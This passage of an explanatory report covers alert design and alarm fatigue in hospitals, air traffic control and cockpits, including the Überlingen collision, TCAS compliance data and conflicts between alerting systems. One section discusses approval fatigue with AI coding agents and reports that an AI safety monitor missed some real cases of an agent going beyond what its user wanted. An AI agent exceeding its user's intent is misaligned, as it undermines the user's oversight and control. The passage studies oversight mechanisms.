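Inappropriate overrides are also more dangerous. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 overrides in intensive care units and judged 82 percent of them appropriate. They counted 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The difference supports the criteria they used to judge overrides, although reviewers who know that a patient was harmed may judge the override more harshly.

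Some models distinguish real cases from false ones too poorly for any alert threshold to work well. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a model that comes with a widely used American hospital record system. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, developed in 7 percent of 38,455 hospital stays. At the threshold they tested, the model would have raised alerts in 18 percent of stays and missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of its alerts would have been true. These rates imply a d′ of about 0.5, so a higher threshold would have missed even more cases and a lower one would have produced even more false alerts.

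A simple alert can still save lives if staff have a clear response to it. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, introduced screening in random order on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, with about 60,000 patients. The alert appeared when a patient showed at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It flagged about 15 percent of patients on the screened wards. Patients on those wards had a 15 percent lower risk of dying in hospital within 90 days than patients on wards where the alerts stayed hidden, with a plausible range of 7 to 23 percent. The trial measured deaths directly, whereas acceptance rates and positive predictive value can't show whether an alert saves lives.

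### The 2025 collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner landing at Washington's Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes three alerting problems. A controller responded to an alert, a supervisor did not remember it, and a cockpit system was designed not to give its strongest warning at low altitude.

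The controller's conflict alert began about 26 seconds before the collision. He was finishing an exchange with another helicopter, and about six seconds later he asked the army crew whether they had the airliner in sight. He then told them to pass behind it, but they did not hear this because one of them had briefly pressed the transmit button. The instructor pilot replied that he could see the aircraft and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agreed.

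The controller responded in six seconds, which is fast compared with one study cited by the NTSB, in which expert tower controllers took on average between 14 and 204 seconds to detect various abnormal events. The investigators were more critical of what he said. He asked a question when he should have given both crews a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as climb or turn. The investigators attributed the weaker response to a heavy workload. He was handling both helicopters and airliners, with 12 aircraft on his frequencies 90 seconds before the collision, and asking a question took less mental effort than composing a safety alert.

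Nuisance alerts were common in that tower. Radar replays of the last 18 minutes show five separate conflict alerts, and controllers told investigators that they often received them for aircraft on diverging paths. The NTSB cites Allendoerfer and colleagues' estimate of a nuisance-alert rate of 81 to 87 percent and warns that such rates may desensitise controllers. But it attributes this controller's slight delay to the exchange he was completing, and does not conclude that earlier nuisance alerts slowed him. The accident is therefore weak evidence for a cry-wolf effect.

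The same alert appears whether the system predicts a distant conflict or detects two aircraft already close together, so controllers must work out its urgency themselves. The NTSB recommended alerts that reflect the severity of the conflict.

The supervisor did not recall the alert. He had been in the position for more than two hours without a break, and the NTSB concluded that his long time on duty and complacency had probably made him less alert. It recommended limiting how long supervisors work at a stretch. Changing the alert's threshold would not have helped someone who was no longer following the traffic closely.

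The airliner's TCAS issued a "Traffic, traffic" alert about 20 seconds before impact. The crew had learned not to manoeuvre on that alert alone, because it only prompts pilots to look for another aircraft. TCAS normally follows it with an instruction to climb or descend, but it does not issue these instructions below 900 feet during a descent. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

Designers chose that altitude limit to prevent nuisance alerts, since early versions of TCAS could mistake aircraft waiting on the ground for a threat. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, yet nobody lowered the limit. A newer system would also have given no instruction with its standard limit. In simulations of the accident, allowing that system to give instructions down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent.

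The NTSB recommended that the FAA study whether it can safely lower the limits and, if so, require the change on aircraft that must carry such systems. One accident isn't enough to settle the matter, because lower limits would also produce new alerts during thousands of ordinary landings, when a needless climb is itself risky. The narrower lesson for alert design is that a rule suppressing an alert rests on assumptions about the equipment, which someone has to recheck when the equipment changes.

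### Which remedies work

Of the approaches whose effects have been measured, removing alerts reduces their number the most. Deborah Whalen and colleagues (2014), in *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, changed the default limits on heart monitors at a Boston hospital so that minor changes no longer sounded an alarm. Audible alarms fell by 89 percent, and staff reported no harm from missed events. However, the study compared only one unit before and after the change, and it was too small to rule out a rare missed emergency.

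Briefly delaying an alarm prevents it from sounding for problems that correct themselves. After observing an intensive care unit, Matthias Görges and colleagues (2009) calculated that a 14-second delay would have eliminated half of the alarms that staff ignored or could do nothing about, and a 19-second delay would have eliminated two-thirds. Such delays would be unacceptable for a collision warning that comes 26 seconds ahead. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed a related remedy for air traffic control, a "snooze" function that silences an alert until the situation gets worse.

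Ranking alerts by severity helps people respond to the serious ones. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two hospitals that used the same drug information. Clinicians accepted 29 percent of alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 10 percent at the hospital that displayed them all alike. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100 percent and 34 percent, partly because the system at the hospital with ranked alerts did not let clinicians continue with the order.

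Blocking an order takes decision authority away from the doctor, which can harm patients. In a randomised trial in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near-total block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that makes it more dangerous. Clinicians changed their prescribing after 57 percent of the blocking alerts, compared with 14 percent of the ordinary ones. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed necessary treatment for four patients. Blocks therefore need a fast override for cases their designers did not foresee.

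Tailoring alerts to the patient did not increase how often physicians followed them in a trial with 1,029 physicians. Jon Duke and colleagues (2013) added patients' latest blood results to warnings about drugs that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Physicians who saw the results followed 15.3 percent of the warnings for high-risk patients, compared with 16.8 percent among those who did not see them. Adding facts to a warning does not help a physician who has already dismissed it. The trial did not test using the same facts to decide whether a warning appears at all.

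How an organisation introduces alerts also matters. In the Penda Health study in Nairobi, the AI model graded its comments green, yellow or red, and only red ones interrupted the clinician. At first, clinicians left 35 to 40 percent of visits with a red comment unresolved. After the clinics added coaching and feedback, that share fell to about 20 percent among clinicians who saw the alerts but stayed near 40 percent in the comparison group, whose comments were hidden.

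Process industries manage the total number of alarms each operator receives. In 1994, two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion. Later guidance from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association recommends no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. These targets come largely from experience and engineering judgement, so a higher rate suggests a problem but does not prove that operators cannot keep up.

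A plant can also meet a target by raising thresholds until it misses real faults. Good practice is therefore for engineers to start by asking what the operator should do about each alarm and to remove those that require no action. They then group alarms with a common cause, so that a failed pump produces one message instead of one from every sensor downstream. Grouping reduces the operator's load without raising the threshold for the original fault.

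### Permission requests from AI agents

AI agents that write software or operate a computer have created a new kind of alert. Before the agent edits a file or runs a command, it may ask the user for permission. The user has full authority over each step, but may have to exercise it dozens of times an hour. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

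As with drug alerts, the 93 percent approval rate by itself proves little about fatigue. If 99 percent of the requested actions are harmless, a careful user should approve more than 93 percent. To measure fatigue, a company would have to insert harmful test requests and see whether users catch fewer of them after a long run of harmless ones. The research on phone permissions makes such a decline plausible, since phone users also had to answer the same kind of question repeatedly.

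Users change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Some had apparently stopped approving every step and instead watched the work, intervening when something looked wrong. It is unknown whether they catch more harmful actions that way.

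The remedies for excessive permission requests resemble those for other alerts. One is to limit in advance which files and network connections the agent can reach, then let it act within those limits without asking. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this reduced permission requests by 84 percent in its own use. Another is to let a second AI model approve routine actions and block risky ones. In Anthropic's tests, such a model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Those misses matter most for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database, so it is still worth interrupting the user to ask about them.

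## When an alert contradicts another person's instruction

When TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, tells pilots to climb and the air traffic controller tells them to descend, they have to choose between the two and may have no time to check either. Aviation has had a fixed rule for this conflict since 2003, adopted after a collision that killed 71 people.

### How two aircraft avoid each other

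TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, altitude and closing speed, and estimates the time left until the closest approach. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, above 20,000 feet TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which prompts pilots to look for the other aircraft, when about 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb", which normally calls for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

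If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other an advisory to descend. Neither crew sees the other's advisory. The units keep recalculating the risk of collision, and can increase the required vertical speed to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction.

The design assumes that a pilot reacts within five seconds and then changes the vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. An aircraft flown this way moves about 700 feet up or down in 35 seconds. Two aircraft at the same height will therefore pass about 1,400 feet apart if both crews comply, and about 700 feet apart if one complies and the other stays level. If one crew flies the opposite of its advisory at the same rate, it cancels the other crew's manoeuvre and the aircraft will still be at the same height, so doing the opposite is worse than doing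 nothing.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at a right angle. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute of both flights from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS memory.

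| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. The Boeing's copilot is away from his seat. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's pilot starts to descend just as TCAS issues "climb, climb". The Boeing's TCAS issues "descend, descend", and its captain responds within about two seconds. |
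| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb advisory. The instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:02 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back on the control column, and the descent stops getting steeper. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:05 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the column forward again. |
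| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's TCAS issues "increase descent". |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio. |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's TCAS issues "increase climb". |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The controller did not know that TCAS had issued an advisory. He was alone on duty while a colleague rested, and was moving between two radar screens to handle a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual conflict alert on his screen, and a programming error had disabled the backup telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call Zurich three times. According to the FAA, he could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required him to coordinate with Zurich first. By the time the Boeing's crew reported its descent, the Zurich controller was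 busy at the other screen.

The Tupolev's crew knew more than the controller in one respect, since they had been discussing the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute. But the controller was responsible for separating the aircraft, and they had already begun to obey his urgent instruction when the contrary advisory arrived. He then repeated the instruction and told them that the traffic was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when the Boeing was actually on their left. If the crew believed him, they might have suspected that there was a second aircraft their display did not show.

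Authority within the cockpit was also unclear. The airline's documents named the pilot in the left seat as commander, while the Russian aviation ministry's named the instructor in the right seat. The copilot, who twice drew attention to the climb advisories, had no official role on the flight.

The manuals would not have settled the matter quickly, as the passages collected by the BFU show.

| Document | Guidance to pilots |
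|---|---|
| ICAO operating procedures | Pilots keep "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict |
| ICAO guidance on collision avoidance | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring opposite to an advisory |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must follow an advisory that is inconsistent with their clearance |
| Tupolev flight manual | Looking out and obeying controllers are the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS is an additional one, but manoeuvring against an advisory is prohibited |
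| Boeing operator's manual | Follow the advisory immediately and never manoeuvre against it |

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, had already advised pilots in its training objectives of August 1997 to follow the advisory if a controller's instruction conflicted with it, according to an ICAO letter (2002). But this advice was in an attachment about training, and the main operating procedures did not repeat it.

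The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS advisories in a simulator, while the Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in a classroom and on a parked aircraft. Their airline said they had never experienced a TCAS event in flight.

Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the descending Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, and if the Tupolev had climbed, the Boeing would have passed safely beneath it. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse an advisory, but not while they were within 100 feet of each other in altitude, as these two were for most of their descent. A later version, 7.1, can reverse advisories in that situation.

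### The earlier warning from Japan

The same conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing out of Tokyo towards a DC-10 of the same airline. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but gave the 747's flight number by mistake, and the 747's captain began to descend. TCAS then directed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain kept descending, and so did the DC-10. The pilots avoided a collision only by manoeuvring once they saw each other, and the aircraft passed roughly 135 metres apart. The two aircraft had 677 people aboard, and about 100 of those on the 747 were injured.

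The Japanese case shows that one wrong flight number can cause this, even when the controller is not overloaded or badly equipped. Law (2002) described another warning in *ACAS Bulletin 1*, published by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. In that case, a busy controller gave an avoiding instruction opposite to an advisory. Law was still preparing the bulletin when the Überlingen collision happened.

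### The rule

Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) states that in October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. ICAO added this requirement to its operating procedures in November 2003. In Britain, the current legal wording, given in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. They must change their flight path no more than necessary, tell the controller as soon as their workload allows, and return to their clearance once the conflict is over.

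When a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller may still pass on information about other traffic. Once an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from any other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre.

This part of the rule already existed in 2002 but did not help at Überlingen, because it takes effect only when the controller learns of the advisory. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, partly because the radio channel was busy, and the Tupolev's crew never reported theirs. For this reason, the BFU also recommended sending advisories automatically to controllers' screens, which some control centres now do. Even at those centres, radar updates take several seconds, so pilots cannot assume the controller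 already knows.

The rule has exceptions. Pilots need not follow an advisory if doing so would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby terrain take precedence over TCAS. Even then, a pilot may do less than the advisory requires but may not do the opposite. FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL advised pilots who receive a climb advisory near their aircraft's maximum altitude to "climb at least a little" and not to descend.

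A more disputed exception applies when the crew can see the other aircraft. American guidance in force in 2001 let crews disregard an advisory if they had definitely seen the aircraft that caused it. ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory. At night or at high closing speeds, pilots can also misjudge whether another aircraft is above or below them.

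### Why a fixed rule works better here

A crew that weighed each case on its merits would sometimes do better than one that followed the rule. The controller might know about a third aircraft without a working transponder, or the other aircraft might be reporting a false altitude. But the crew has about five seconds to start the manoeuvre, which is not enough time to question the controller and assess the reply. The Tupolev's crew spent the first several seconds of its advisory in such a discussion.

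The need for coordination is a stronger reason. EUROCONTROL (2007) described an encounter in which the controller told one aircraft to descend and the other to climb, while TCAS told each to do the reverse. Either plan would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. Both crews followed TCAS, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles apart horizontally.

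Suppose that in such encounters each crew independently decides which source to trust, and chooses TCAS 90 percent of the time. Both crews will follow TCAS in 81 percent of encounters and the controller in 1 percent. In the other 18 percent, they will follow different sources and both climb or both descend. A shared rule can prevent these mismatches because each crew knows what the other should be doing. Better judgement about which plan is slightly safer cannot make up for so many mismatches.

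That argument alone would equally support always obeying the controller. TCAS gets priority because it has better information in the last half-minute before a possible collision. According to *ACAS*, a guide for controllers in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, TCAS has more accurate altitude data than the controller's radar and reassesses its advisory every second. It also works when the controller is overloaded, has confused two flight numbers or has not noticed the conflict. A resolution advisory is most likely in those situations, because TCAS issues one only after normal separation has begun to fail.

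Following a needless advisory usually does little harm, because the aircraft leaves its assigned altitude by a few hundred feet and then returns. If following a false advisory were as dangerous as ignoring a true one, the case for automatic obedience would be much weaker.

### Whether pilots follow the rule

Crews do not always follow TCAS advisories, even when the rule is clear. On 10 June 2011, a controller's error put a Germanwings Airbus A319 and a Hahn Air business jet on conflicting courses over Switzerland. TCAS issued a descent advisory to the Airbus and a climb advisory to the jet. The jet's crew began to climb, then accepted a controller's clearance to descend. The aircraft passed about 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, and neither crew saw the other. Both of the jet's pilots were experienced managers at their company, whose procedures required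 them to follow the advisory. Investigators could not explain why they had not followed it.

Some of the most serious incidents involve a crew that failed to follow an advisory. EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 cases in which aircraft had come too close together and classed seven in the most severe category, two of which involved this failure.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) measured compliance on a much larger scale for EUROCONTROL, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace that covered more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft received 1,256 initial advisories, about one every 7,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would encounter one roughly every nine years.

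Michalski and Drozdowski used two methods to assess the advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. In Method A, they checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. In Method B, they allowed the pilot five seconds to react and then checked whether the vertical speed was changing quickly enough.

| Result eight seconds after the advisory | Method A | Method B |
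|---|---|---|
| Followed, all flights | 38% | 55% |
| Followed, airline flights only | 41% | 59% |
| Flown in the opposite direction, all flights | 34% | 1% |
| Climb and descend advisories followed | 24% | 31% |
| Climb and descend advisories flown in the opposite direction | 12% | 3% |

The methods differ most on "level off" advisories, which made up 65 percent of the total. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the advisory sounds. A pilot who reacts after five seconds and applies the prescribed acceleration will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute three seconds after that. Method A can count this as flying in the opposite direction, although the pilot responded as the designers expect. About 90 percent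 of the opposite responses under Method A were to level-off advisories.

Method B has the reverse weakness because it counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changes the vertical speed in the wrong direction after the advisory. An aircraft that keeps descending steadily after a climb advisory counts as "no response", even though it may be matching the other aircraft's manoeuvre. The true share of dangerous responses is therefore probably above 1 percent and well below 34 percent.

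The findings on climb and descend advisories are more worrying because they depend little on the method. Under Method B, crews followed 31 percent, responded too weakly to 39 percent and made no measurable response to 23 percent. Allowing more time for a response barely raised compliance. Compliance was also poor at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to have seen the other aircraft and decided that it was no threat.

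In close encounters, following the advisory seemed to increase the distance between the aircraft. Crews who followed a descend advisory passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 393 feet, compared with 250 feet for those who did not respond. These averages come from only five and nine cases, respectively, so the estimate of the benefit is weak.

The study has other limits. The radar system processed data every four seconds and smoothed the altitudes, so the timing of each response is approximate. In 84 percent of encounters only one aircraft received an advisory, so most of these lapses could not have upset a coordinated manoeuvre. The study also did not examine why pilots failed to comply, so it cannot show how often they were obeying a controller. It is evidence of poor compliance in general, but not of how the priority rule performs when a controller contradicts TCAS.

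### Improving compliance

Training is the obvious remedy for an event that a pilot may meet only a few times in a career. The BFU recommended simulator sessions that include advisories. The difference between the two crews at Überlingen supports this, although one accident is not enough to separate the effect of training from that of the manuals. The pilots in the Swiss incident knew the rule and still broke it, so training should include the harder case, in which a controller gives a contrary instruction after the crew has started to follow TCAS.

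Airlines can also check how their own pilots respond. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, from the airline trade association IATA, recommends applying Method B to data from aircraft recorders and correcting weaknesses through training. Recorders avoid most of radar's timing problems, and the airline can ask the crew what happened.

Reducing needless advisories would help too. Many level-off advisories concern aircraft that would have levelled off anyway, which may lead pilots to take advisories less seriously. ICAO recommends climbing or descending at less than 1,500 feet per minute over the last 1,000 feet before an assigned altitude if another aircraft is near the next level. Some Airbus autopilots can reduce the rate automatically after a traffic advisory. Suppressing advisories is riskier, as the 2025 Washington collision showed. Better displays may also help, since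 pilots are more willing to accept an alert that matches their traffic display.

A more direct solution is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. Airbus introduced this function on the A380 in 2009, included it on the A350 and made it available for its A320 and A330 families. If the autopilot is on when TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the autopilot flies the required climb or descent while the pilots monitor it, and they can disconnect it at any time. On many other aircraft, pilots must still switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves.

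Having the autopilot fly the advisory should reduce late and weak responses, which together were far more common in the radar data than deliberate reversals. A crew that is still discussing a contradiction no longer delays the manoeuvre, because the autopilot follows the advisory unless the crew deliberately intervenes. But a pilot determined to obey the controller can still disconnect the autopilot, so the priority rule remains necessary.

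Newer collision-avoidance software may also reduce the number of advisories. Designers developed ACAS Xa partly to cut needless alerts, and EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists it alongside TCAS version 7.1 as meeting the European requirement. Any improvement in compliance will depend on whether pilots find its advisories more credible, which only in-service data can show.

### When other workplaces can use the rule

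The rule "follow the machine" suits other conflicts between an alert and a person's instruction only under fairly strict conditions. The operator must have too little time to consult the person who gave the instruction. The machine must have relevant information that this person lacks, and a good record in the circumstances where the rule will apply. Following a false alert must also do much less harm than ignoring a true one.

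A crane's overload alarm may sound while a supervisor is signalling the operator to keep lifting. The supervisor cannot feel or measure the load, the crane may tip if the operator hesitates for even a second, and stopping the lift usually only loses time. A site rule can therefore require the operator to stop and the supervisor to stop signalling until the operator has checked the load.

When a dose warning contradicts a doctor's order, the nurse should usually pause and ask the doctor, with a named person to decide if the doctor cannot be reached. The doctor may have information about the patient that the software lacks, withholding the drug may be as harmful as giving it, and there is normally time to call. For emergencies with no time to call, the hospital would need evidence that the warning is right more often than the doctor before giving the warning priority.

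The case for a fixed rule is stronger when several operators receive linked instructions, as when a control system directs two vehicles to pass on opposite sides, because each operator's safety then depends on the others following the system. Everyone who might give a contrary instruction needs to know the rule and have a quick way to learn that an alert is active. If an organisation trains only the people who receive alerts, others may still give instructions that contradict those alerts.

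## When two automatic systems contradict each other

Pilots have good reason to follow TCAS over a controller. When two automatic systems contradict each other, the operator often has no such reason to prefer one, and may not know how either produced its result. Engineers call such a contradiction dissonance. Song's 2002 MIT doctoral thesis, *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems*, applies the term when alerting systems suggest different threat levels or different ways to resolve a hazard.

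### How two working systems come to disagree

Many airliners carry two generations of ground-proximity warning systems. The basic system uses a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below. The enhanced system uses a terrain map that also covers the ground ahead. If an aircraft flies level towards a cliff, the radar altimeter may show ample height until it is too late to climb. The enhanced system gives a caution about 45 seconds before impact and an order to pull up at about 22 seconds, according to Hansman's lecture notes *Information & Signal Detection Theory*. But if a hill is missing from the map, the basic system may sound while the enhanced one stays silent.

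*Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis* (Song and Kuchar, 2003) traces contradictions between alerting systems to sensor error and to differences in the systems' logic. Systems that use different measurements, predictions or thresholds will sometimes disagree even if every sensor is perfect. Better sensors cannot remove those disagreements, and better logic may not help when a sensor is wrong, so designers need to know which cause dominates.

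### Ways of combining two systems

*White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (Kuchar, 1998) describes three arrangements in which two systems can detect the same hazard.

| Detection | How it works | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Both systems watch the hazard all the time | Basic and enhanced ground-proximity warning | One may sound while the other stays silent |
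| Complete inhibition | One system switches off when the other takes over | A proposed system replaces TCAS during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways | The level of threat may jump at the changeover |
| Partitioned | Both systems run, but each watches different objects | The proposed system watches aircraft on the parallel approach, and TCAS watches all others | The two may order opposite manoeuvres against different aircraft |

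Simultaneous operation gives the most protection against missed hazards, because one system may catch what the other cannot. It also lets a manufacturer add a new system without changing and recertifying the old one. Inhibition and partitioning reduce contradictory alerts, but designers must decide exactly when responsibility passes from one system to the other. If the boundary is too narrow, small changes in the aircraft's position could switch responsibility for a hazard back and forth.

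Kuchar also describes three ways for two systems to present advice. Both can give identical advice, so the operator need not know which one produced it. One can report the situation while the other gives commands. Or each can give its own commands, which may contradict each other, so someone must set a priority.

In 1998, Kuchar classed the two ground-proximity systems as a split arrangement, in which the enhanced system supplies information and the basic one supplies commands. But the enhanced alerts in Hansman's notes end in "Pull Up", which is also the basic system's command. Identical commands mean the pilot does not have to choose between manoeuvres, but they do not resolve cases in which only one system sounds. Kuchar was most concerned about cases in which one system raises its threat level while the other lowers it.

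### Finding the dangerous disagreements

Two systems can give different outputs (indicated dissonance) without the operator seeing a conflict between them (perceived dissonance). Pilots learn that the enhanced ground-proximity system should sound before the basic one, so they need not see a conflict when only the enhanced system sounds. Kuchar warns that if the basic system sounds first, perhaps because of an error in the terrain map, the pilot may not fully trust it, even though it is right.

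Two automatic systems can contradict each other even when both measure perfectly, because they may use different criteria for an alert. For example, system A might sound when an aircraft is less than 30 seconds from a hillside, while system B sounds when it is less than 3,000 metres away.

| Closing speed | A sounds at | B sounds at | Period when only one sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 metres per second | 1,800 m | 3,000 m | B alone for 20 seconds |
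| 100 metres per second | 3,000 m | 3,000 m | None |
| 150 metres per second | 4,500 m | 3,000 m | A alone for 10 seconds |
| 250 metres per second | 7,500 m | 3,000 m | A alone for 18 seconds |

All of these disagreements come from the systems' logic, but sensor error causes others and can reverse the order in which the alerts are expected to sound. At 105 metres per second, A should sound first, at 3,150 metres. If the error in B's distance reading has a standard deviation of 100 metres, B will already be sounding by then in about 7 percent of approaches.

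Whether a disagreement is dangerous depends on how the pilot responds. Suppose she waits until both systems sound, then needs 15 seconds to react and climb clear. At 150 metres per second, B's alert leaves her 20 seconds, which is enough. At 250 metres per second, it leaves her 12 seconds and she hits the hill. Waiting for both alerts is fatal at any speed above 200 metres per second.

Song and Kuchar's *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. II. Avoidance and mitigation* (2003) finds such regions by backward reachability analysis. The method starts with the disaster and traces the process's possible movements backwards to identify every earlier state from which the contradiction can lead there. Designers can then change the thresholds or the way the operator controls the process.

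In the example, raising B's threshold to 4,500 metres would make the pilot's policy safe up to 300 metres per second. But at 60 metres per second, B would then sound 75 seconds before impact, adding needless alerts on slow approaches near high ground. The airline could instead tell pilots to act on whichever alert comes first. They would always have at least 30 seconds before impact, but they would also respond to both systems' false alarms. Under a priority rule, pilots could follow A above 100 metres per second, where it gives more warning than B.

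Displays and training address the perceived conflict. A display that shows both time and distance to the hill would let the pilot see why only A is sounding. Training could teach her that it is normal for A to sound alone at high speed, but it must not lead her to conclude that a lone alert can wait.

Song applied the full method to an aircraft-spacing system that existed only as a concept, and to possible conflicts between TCAS and a proposed system for resolving traffic conflicts. The analysis identified which manoeuvres the new system could order without leading to a later contradiction with TCAS. The method can find such problems before anyone flies the equipment, but it depends on a correct model of how operators respond, and the 737 MAX accidents showed that this is hard to get right.

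### Ranking alerts about different hazards

Contradictions also arise between systems that monitor different hazards, a case Kuchar left out of his scheme. *Design and Evaluation of an Integrated Avionics Alerting System* (Dorneich, Ververs and Good, 2001) reproduces a pilot's account of one such contradiction after take-off from New York's LaGuardia airport. At about 1,000 feet, in cloud, TCAS commanded a descent of more than 2,000 feet per minute. The crew complied and came out of the cloud at 900 feet, where the ground-proximity system announced "too low, terrain". For a while, both systems gave their spoken alerts at once.

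The pilot chose to climb, reasoning that a collision with the other aircraft was possible but hitting the ground was certain. He also switched TCAS to a mode that gives no manoeuvre instructions. Dorneich and colleagues treat both alerts as valid and point out that the separate systems had no shared mechanism for prioritising the alerts.

Pilots should not have to work out which alert takes priority at 900 feet. Aircraft and equipment manufacturers now build an order of priority into the cockpit, and regulators approve it. For example, a terrain warning normally stops TCAS from issuing manoeuvre instructions. American rules also require that crews be able to detect and understand alerts when several occur together. Under guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013), an alert should appear only while its condition exists, which keeps old messages from competing with new ones.

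Most rankings depend on how soon the operator must act, but designers set different thresholds. Dorneich and colleagues class any alert that needs a response within 60 seconds as time-critical. *ALARMS* (2012), a design for managing alerts on future aircraft, reserves its top level for hazards that leave less than ten seconds to act, and treats one that leaves 30 seconds as a caution. If two suppliers used these scales in one cockpit, the less urgent alert could outrank the more urgent one. One organisation therefore has to set the order for the whole cockpit or control room.

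A fixed priority order assumes that the higher-ranked alert is true. Suppose that, because of an outdated map, only 20 percent of terrain warnings in one area are true, while 90 percent of traffic instructions there are true. If ignoring a true alert of either kind would be equally disastrous, a rule that always puts terrain first leads the pilot to act on the weaker evidence. The rule may also hide the stronger evidence by suppressing the traffic instruction.

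Designers can reduce this danger by silencing the lower-ranked alert but leaving it on the screen. They can also remove an alert's priority when its sensor fails a self-test, or look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both alerts, such as a climb that avoids the ground and passes above the other aircraft. They must recheck each suppression rule when equipment changes, as the 2025 Washington collision showed.

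### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Ranking alerts is hardest when several seem to indicate different problems but come from a single fault. This happened before both fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019.

The aircraft has two sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing fitted larger engines that tended to pitch the nose up at high angles, and added a function called MCAS to counteract this. With the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when one sensor's reading exceeded a threshold. Pilots could counter this with electric switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds later.

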